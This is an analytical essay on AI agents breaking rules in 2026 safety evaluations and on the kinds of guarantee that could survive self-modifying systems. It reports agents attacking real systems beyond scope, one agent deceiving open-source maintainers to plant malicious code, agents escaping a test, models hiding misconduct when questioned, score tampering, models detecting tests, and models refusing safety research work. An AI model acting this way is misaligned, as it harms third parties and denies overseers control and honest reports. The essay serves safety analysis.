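*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested five models on simulated hacking puzzles with set rules. It counted a run as cheating if the model tried to reach the goal by an action that was out of scope or explicitly forbidden. All five models cheated in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a rate of 14.1 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports 12.6 per cent for OpenAI's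 GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. When questioned afterwards, the models often failed to admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

So these three models kept to the rules in at least 85 runs out of 100. The rates overstate how often models ignored an explicit ban, because they also include unintended shortcuts.

A week later AISI found worse behaviour in its own tests. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise on two simulated networks, which the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the internet.

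| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainers. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. One maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

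Nine runs out of 43 is 21 per cent, but that would be a misleading estimate of how often Mythos 5 does this, because the runs were not all independent. AISI says the 19 actions fell into a few connected groups and came mainly from one agent's sustained effort. That agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them.

AISI had also created much of the opportunity by deliberately leaving the internet open and switching off the developers' cyber classifiers. In a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task look unsolvable within its intended scope. In its account of the two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI notes that the prompt listed some systems as out of scope but didn't specify how the agents could use the internet. No agent broke out of its sandbox. AISI can't yet say when, or whether, the agents thought the people they were dealing with were real.

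These mistakes only partly explain the behavior. Some agents behaved this way even though they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI had also thought it unnecessary to forbid deceiving strangers, because developers had trained the models to behave well.

### Other break-ins

Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models acted on the open internet during hacking tests, all built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but somebody had connected the tests to the internet by mistake. A rule against attacking real systems would have had limited use because the models had false information about which systems were real.

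Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) summarises two further cases, both involving OpenAI's agents. In July, agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal hacking tests and into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. This case is more serious than AISI's in one respect, because the agents did get out of the test. In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government portal for health statistics and read files that were not public.

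### GPT-6 Astra, better and worse than its predecessor

Before OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, AISI tested whether it would attempt the same kind of attack as Mythos 5 had. This time the institute simulated everything, including the internet, and again switched off the cyber classifiers. Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack, Help Net Security reports.

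Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A hospital that has its machine ask before acting would need to make sure that somebody answers yes or no.

OpenAI's own tests produced more favourable results for Astra. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company designed a test of whether a model exceeds its scope when a task is very hard or impossible. On its launch page for Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none, without the safeguards used in the public version. In its safety overview, OpenAI also reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic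 office settings. The launch announcement left out AISI's findings, as the security company Socket pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

Both sets of figures can be right because the tests put models in different situations. OpenAI built its test from a known incident, and a developer who knows what went wrong can train against it. A model may then avoid that kind of violation and still commit others. AISI says that past incidents are a useful source of tests, but that someone also has to find failures no earlier model has shown, which it calls an open problem. A test with few cases can also miss a rare fault, just as a short simulation can.

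The main reason to doubt AISI's 29.2 per cent figure is that Astra may have detected the simulation and behaved differently because of it. According to Transformer, an AI newsletter, Astra often considered whether it was in a simulation. A model that correctly concludes that it is in one has less reason to hold back. But AISI also notes that in earlier incidents, other developers' models wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated just before acting on real ones.

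A model that detects a test might behave better or worse than it otherwise would, so detection could distort results in either direction. Detecting a test doesn't take much information. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and worked out who was operating it, despite the institute's precautions.

OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that existing safeguards might not be enough for future models. Neither report gives a count of violations, so the shelving is better evidence of OpenAI's concern than of how often the model exceeded its scope. It does show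 that a developer can find such behaviour before release and act on it.

The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November with stricter safeguards than the version AISI had tested, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. On 1 December AISI published results for its hardest simulated company network, where the task was to gain control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A set-up error had given the models more initial access than AISI intended.

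AISI had asked the models to break in, so they broke no rule, and the test is evidence about their ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models built and repaired their own tools, at a median cost of $168 per successful run for the newer model. No security staff were watching the network. Even so, if a hospital's safeguards depend on a machine being unable to write a program that gets past them, the hospital should not expect that inability to last.

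### How many fit the objection

The cases fall into three groups, based on what happened to the rule. In the first, the system changed the rule, or the code or records that the rule depended on. In the second, the rule stayed in place and the system ignored or bypassed it. In the third, no rule covered what the system did. The table omits the general cheating rates because they mix the second and third groups, and the Australian break-in because too few details are public.

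| Case | What happened to the rule | An override? |
|---|---|---|
| EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic | Changed | Yes |
| The AI Scientist's time limit | Changed, or nearly | Yes, at least as an attempt |
| The Darwin Gödel Machine's test score | Changed in effect | Yes |
| OpenAI's model posting in public | Ignored | For one action |
| The same model seeking private solutions | Ignored | For one action |
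| The Hugging Face break-in | Ignored | Close to one |
| GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks | Ignored, where the scope was explicit | No |
| AISI's 19 actions | Mostly not covered | No |
| Claude's four incidents | Not covered | No |
| EURISKO's war-game fleets | Not covered | No |
| The AI Scientist's relaunching and storage | Not covered | No |
| The December network test | Not covered | No |

Three of the twelve cases fully fit the objection. In each, the system wrote or changed a program, nothing stopped the new code from running, the code had access to the limit or the score, and the system had some tendency to produce such code. All three date from before 2026. The rules concerned a ranking, a running time and a test score, and none protected people.

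Three more cases come close to a full override. In one, OpenAI's long-running model got past a barrier for a particular purpose, but the company could still pause it, so the other controls kept working. In another, the Hugging Face agents came closer because they continued their work outside the test meant to contain them.

Some of this sorting is debatable. AISI meant its agents to attack only the simulated networks, so a strict reader could count the 19 actions as a case of ignoring a rule. Reclassifying them would not change the number of overrides. In none of the twelve cases did a machine delete a rule protecting people and carry on without it. The critics argue that this could happen, so its absence doesn't refute them, but the more frequent problem in 2026 was that the rules remained in place and did not control what the machine did.

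### Runs without violations

Most runs in these reports were uneventful. In AISI's July exercise, 112 of the 122 runs involved no unsanctioned action, even with the internet open and the classifiers off. Anthropic searched its transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first search flagged. According to Anthropic, the review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. That is about one for every 2.3 million transcripts reviewed, though the rate would be far higher in a test wrongly connected to the internet. The search would also miss violations that didn't involve the internet, and Claude may fail to notice some kinds of misconduct by other Claude models.

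AISI has also tested for a more deliberate kind of disobedience. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used four advanced models as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage. Two of the models, both versions of Claude, often refused to engage with the safety work. Refusal isn't sabotage, but a laboratory that depended on these models would still need another way to do the work.

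Testers chose many of the conditions because they were unlike ordinary use. They switched off classifiers to measure what a model could do at its worst, and they set nearly impossible tasks. A hospital that kept its safeguards on and gave its machine achievable work should see fewer violations than AISI did. The other conditions might be harder to avoid, because staff misconfigure systems outside laboratories too, and a machine assigned to find a bed in a full ward in January also has no permitted way to complete its task.

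People and monitors caught most of what went wrong, but usually afterwards. Lenat investigated H59 because its score was suspiciously high. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July and shut everything down within an hour, but the activity had begun on 25 July. The alarm came from general network monitoring because nobody was watching the exercise as it ran. AISI acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant. It has since started checking its older tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

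## What kind of guarantee could survive self-modification

A hospital that wants more protection than vigilant staff can provide might ask the company that sells the admissions machine to guarantee that no frail patient will go home to an empty house. The company could say yes and mean any of four things. It may have a mathematical proof about a model of the machine. It may have run many tests without a failure and calculated an upper limit on the failure rate. It may have written a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the machine is safe enough for a particular use. Or it may be promising to act in certain ways, such as stopping the machine when an alarm sounds, and to let outsiders audit whether it keeps that promise.

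| Guarantee | What it covers | What voids it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | everything the machine can do in the model | a world that differs from the model, a badly written rule, or new code |
| Statistical bound | the failure rate of one version in conditions like those of the tests | a new version, new conditions, or failures that nobody notices |
| Safety case | a stated system in a stated use | any change or discovery that breaks a step of the argument |
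| Audited promise | the company's conduct | a change of policy, or records that the auditor can't see |

### Three million discharges

If a machine fails in a fraction *p* of cases, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for a small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 discharges without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. If the rate were higher, a clean record this long would happen less than one time in 20.

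The company needs about three million trials without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million. A hospital with 20,000 discharges a year would take 150 years to supply them. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million trials. The company could simulate three million discharges much faster, but the bound would then apply only to simulated patients.

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles safely. They conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. "Probably" has to be read loosely here, because a car that fails once in a million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of covering a million miles without failing. For 95 per cent confidence, the car would need to cover three million miles without failing.

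They also point out that the bound can stop holding even if the car doesn't change. If other drivers get used to driverless cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the miles already driven no longer represent the miles to come. Attackers cause a worse version of this problem, because they look for the rare inputs that random testing misses. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, but users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release.

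Redundancy can reduce the testing needed to show a failure rate of one in a million if the checkers' misses are independent. If each of two such checkers misses one unsafe discharge in 1,000, both will miss the same one only once in a million, and each checker needs only about 3,000 clean trials. But two language models trained on similar text may well miss the same cases, so a company would need three million trials to establish by testing alone that they fail together only once in a million.

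### A thousand rewrites

All these trials tested one version of the machine. If the company changes the code, the new version may fail in different cases, and the old results are evidence about it only if there is reason to think the change makes no difference. A programmer who corrects the spelling on a printed form can probably show that the discharge decisions stay the same. This is much harder to show for a language model, since training GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of insecure code was enough to change its answers to questions that had nothing to do with code.

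Repeating the tests after every change would take three billion trials for a thousand changes, at three million trials each. The company could instead try to measure how reliable the rewriting is. Suppose each rewrite preserves the rules with probability 0.999, given that all the earlier ones did. The chance that a thousand rewrites all preserve them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The chance falls below one half after 693 rewrites, which an admissions machine that rewrote itself three times a day would reach in under eight months.

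For the rules to have a 99 per cent chance of surviving a thousand rewrites, each rewrite has to preserve them with a probability of about 0.99999. By the 3/*n* rule, the company would need 300,000 clean rewrites to support that figure, 300 times as many as it wants to make. It would also have to establish that each one was clean.

If every rewrite carries the same chance of losing the rules, however small, they will almost certainly be lost eventually. The rules could last forever if that chance fell fast enough. For example, if the first rewrite has a 0.001 chance of losing the rules and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the chances add up to 0.002, so the rules have at least a 99.8 per cent chance of lasting forever. Nobody has shown how to build a series of versions that keeps halving the risk. A proof is attractive because, if its assumptions hold, the chance of failure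 is zero at every step.

### A machine that proves its improvements

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that changes itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. The program starts with a formal goal, such as the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life, and ordinary code for dealing with the world. It also has axioms that describe its hardware, its goal, its starting code and whatever its makers know about its surroundings.

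1. A part of the program called the proof searcher produces pairs, each made up of a candidate program and a proof.
2. It can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or applying a rule of inference, so an incorrect theorem can't get in.
3. It continues until it proves that running the candidate now will achieve more of the goal than leaving the code alone.
4. The machine runs the candidate, which may rewrite anything, including the proof searcher.

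If the machine leaves its code alone, it can still find a better rewrite later, so it won't make a small improvement now if waiting is expected to bring a larger one. Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is therefore the best available, given the goal, the axioms and the original way of searching for proofs.

The machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove, and Schmidhuber accepts that in some environments it would never prove one. The hospital's conservative checker refused harmless routines for the same reason. The Darwin Gödel Machine borrows its name from Schmidhuber's machine but tests its changes instead of proving them.

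The larger problem for the hospital is that the machine keeps a component only as long as that component serves the stated goal. Schmidhuber's later essay *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) describes every rewrite as optimal by that goal, "even those rewrites that destroy the proof searcher". If the goal counts free beds, and the machine can prove that deleting the supervising program would free ten beds a week instead of six, it will delete the program, and its proof will be correct. The hospital therefore has to write its rules into the goal, or change step 3 so that the machine must also prove that the new version will obey them.

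### Löb's theorem

The stricter step 3 works well enough when the new version is a fixed routine, because the old version can analyse what the routine does. It becomes difficult when the new version also chooses actions by searching for proofs, because the old version can't check every proof in advance and so has to establish that whatever the new version proves will be true. LessWrong's *tiling agents* uses "tiling" for an agent that keeps making similar or slightly better versions of itself, and "Löbian obstacle" for its inability to trust them in this way.

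The name comes from the logician Martin Löb, who published his theorem in 1955. Let T be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, let P be any statement in it, and write □P for the statement that T proves P. Löb's theorem is this:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The formula □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. Anyone who trusts T would accept the formula for every P. But by Löb's theorem, T can prove the formula only when it can also prove P.

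The proof uses a sentence S that amounts to "if T proves S, then P". Gödel's method for building sentences that refer to themselves guarantees that S exists.

1. Assume that T proves □P → P.
2. If T proved S, it could also prove □S, because checking a proof is a mechanical matter. From S and □S together it could prove P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □S → □P.
3. Putting steps 1 and 2 together, T proves □S → P.
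4. But S is equivalent to □S → P, so T has proved S.
5. Since T proves S, it also proves □S.
6. From steps 3 and 5, T proves P.

Now suppose the admissions machine reasons in T and must decide whether to install a successor that also reasons in T. The successor will carry out an action only if T proves the action safe. To approve the successor, the old machine must prove in T that if T proves an action safe, the action is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a given action only if it already proves that action safe. The old machine would therefore have to check each of the successor's actions beforehand, which would leave little reason to have a successor.

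Adding a general assumption to T that its safety proofs can be trusted would make those proofs worthless. If T proved, for every action, that provable safety implies safety, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every action safe, including discharging every patient in the hospital tonight.

The successor isn't necessarily dangerous. It may be an exact copy of the old machine, and a mathematician with good reasons to trust T can reasonably trust them both. But the machine can't justify that trust using T alone. A Gödel machine would face this obstacle whenever the value of a rewrite depended on later rewrites that the new version would justify by its own proofs.

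One partial solution is to let the old machine reason in a stronger system than its successor. Let T₁ be T plus the assumption that everything T proves is true. A machine that reasons in T₁ can trust a successor that reasons in T. Adding the same assumption about T₁ gives T₂, and so on. But each successor reasons in a weaker system than its parent, so the levels run out. A machine that starts at T₁₀₀₀ can begin a chain of a thousand successors, and the last one can't approve a successor this way.

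Designers can also freeze the proof checker and require every version to pass its actions through it. The old machine then has to prove only that the new code can't bypass the checker. People judge whether the checker's approvals are reliable, and they have their own grounds for trusting T. The machine can never improve its logic, but that seems a small loss for an admissions machine, which needs better forecasts far more than better logic. A reference monitor on the bed register works in much the same way.

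A third approach is to give up certainty. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though Armstrong didn't show that such agents would keep their properties. The paper sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility, using versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned its present circumstances. These are early results about ideal agents. The 37 per cent figure also applies again if a machine is 99.9 per cent sure of each successor, unless its confidence rises from one successor to the next.

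### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and the sixteen other researchers behind *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, who include Bengio and Omohundro, want proofs or calculated bounds about what an AI does to the outside world. They use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for any design with three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what its makers are unsure of;
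- a **safety specification**, which defines the acceptable effects, with levels of risk that society would ideally settle by collective deliberation;
- a **verifier**, which produces a certificate, open to inspection, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The certificate can be a proof that covers every input, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that bound that improves with more computing. A shield on a water tank is a small example of the same structure, with a model of the flow, a rule about the level and an algorithm that checks the model against the rule. Bengio's predictor without goals would estimate the probability of harm instead of proving anything.

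The design suits a machine that changes, because the verifier stays in place and each new version needs a new certificate before it runs. A version that the verifier can't analyse doesn't run. The requirement for a certificate is what survives the thousand rewrites, so somebody has to protect the verifier, the specification and the world model from the machine.

The main objection is that nobody can write the world model, which Dalrymple and colleagues require to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. For a water tank this takes a few lines. For the eighty-year-old woman it would have to cover her stairs, her neighbour's habits, next week's shortage of nurses and what the porters do with a printed list. The specification is no easier to write, because a rule against harming people needs formal definitions of harm and causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues agree that neither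 is easy to formalise in general. If the model leaves out the hotel, the company can have a valid proof that no patient goes home alone even if the woman spends the night alone in the hotel.

A machine can also apply a correct rule to wrong facts. The cube was somewhere else more than half the times that Waldner's robot arm applied its rule for clearing the forbidden cell. A proof about what the robot does when the cube is in that cell would not have prevented these errors.

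The proponents' best reply is that a model can be wrong and still useful if all its errors are on the cautious side. Suppose that of 1,000 frail patients, 850 have somebody at home, but the hospital's records confirm this for only 600. A cautious model treats the other 400 as living alone. This protects the 150 who do, but keeps the other 250 in hospital unnecessarily. They also suggest defining harm separately for each setting, and using several specifications at once when no single one is adequate.

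They add that tests also rest on strong assumptions, particularly that future conditions will resemble the tests, while a written model at least states its assumptions so that people can dispute them. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better engineering theory later cut the rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade, although no engineer has a perfect model of wind and rivers.

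The comparison is encouraging, but unlike wind, a machine that searches for high-scoring plans will tend to find what the engineers left out of their calculations whenever the omission helps it free a bed. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations, and that designers should therefore assume the world will drift away from the conditions of their tests. These changes also make a world model outdated.

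Results from 2025 and 2026 don't settle the dispute. Some come from small test environments, such as Waldner's nine-cell grid and the simulated ground near lava. Others, such as the theorems about an honest predictor, hold only under conditions that a hospital can't easily meet. Because the register and the routine are both software, a hospital could reasonably expect a certificate that no routine will ever change more than five bed assignments a week, but it shouldn't expect one that no patient will come to harm.

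### Safety cases for training

A company that can prove some things and only test others needs a way to combine the proofs with the test results. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases for this, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes in its critique of how AI researchers have adopted the idea. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable risk, and a safety case makes that claim only for a given context.

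A safety case for the admissions machine might rest on three claims. The first is that every discharge order passes through the checker, which engineers can prove as a property of the register. The second is that the checker misses fewer than 1 per cent of unsafe discharges, which 300 test cases without a miss would support. The third is that a doctor answers every alarm within half an hour, which the hospital can establish from its records. If the machine starts booking hotel rooms, the first claim is still true but no longer enough, because a patient can now leave without a discharge order. Somebody who rereads the written argument can see which step has failed, but could not learn this from a failure rate alone.

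AI companies have begun to apply the idea to training. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any such run on a frontier model. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

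Training changes a model repeatedly, so people who write a safety case before a run are arguing about versions that don't exist yet. They can't rely much on the good behaviour of any one version. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) acknowledges this and relies more heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when the company is least sure of a model's values. It also requires a safety review before staff use a model, and another before release.

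The September guidelines have three technical parts: containment, live monitoring, and training that doesn't reward misconduct. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI wants developers to record agents' actions in storage that nobody can overwrite, and to track whether models recognise that they are being tested. It also wants urgent alerts to reach someone on call and pause the run automatically. The guidelines don't cover the use of a model after training.

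Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives a fuller account of who has to approve a case. A colleague who did not help write the case writes a dissent that looks for flaws in it and estimates the risk independently, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw. This is the most useful provision for a system that keeps changing, because it makes permission to continue depend on whether the case still holds.

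The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about any method that works by listing risks, and such a list can leave something out, just as a list of rules can. He would also count a model's attempt at misconduct as an incident even when a barrier stops it. This makes statistical sense, because if barriers stop 99 attempts in 100, a company that counts only the successful ones will have a hundredth of the evidence about the problem.

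### What an auditor could check

The company that trains the model also writes the safety case, and it can rewrite its own policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes company policies that set conditions for halting development and express an intention to explore outside oversight. The companies may revise these policies as they learn more. Such a promise survives a change in the model quite easily, but it may not survive a change in the company's interests, which is why outsiders want to look at the records.

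On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models from inside the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms. Apollo Research will spend four months with a team of six examining four claims:

- training didn't reward subversion, meaning covert work against the developers' intentions;
- demanding tests don't bring it out;
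- models haven't attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including cases that the company's own tests and monitors missed. Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internals during training.

Auditors with this kind of access can check some claims quite precisely. They can test a monitor by planting 300 violations in old records. If it catches every one, it probably misses fewer than 1 per cent of violations like those. They can compare a digital fingerprint of the model in use with that of the model in the safety case, and check whether runs actually paused after past alarms. But they can't plant a kind of violation that nobody has thought of, so Apollo's last claim, which covers reasoning that no one has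 yet seen, is the hardest to check.

The terms also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its findings. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of its findings from an earlier pilot, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic has offered METR "employee-like access" to its systems, but Anthropic's staff are not to share the designs of its models. An auditor would want to know about these designs because a new one can make a model harder to monitor.

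A four-month assessment may describe models that the company has replaced by the time the report comes out. Auditors could avoid this problem by examining how the company approves changes. They might check 300 randomly chosen past changes for a safety case, a dissent, an answer to the dissent and the required signatures. If all 300 had them, probably fewer than 1 per cent of the changes in that period lacked any of them. The auditors wouldn't need to understand the models, and the result would cover models that had since gone out of use. None of the four November assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mowshowitz cites this as one way the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.
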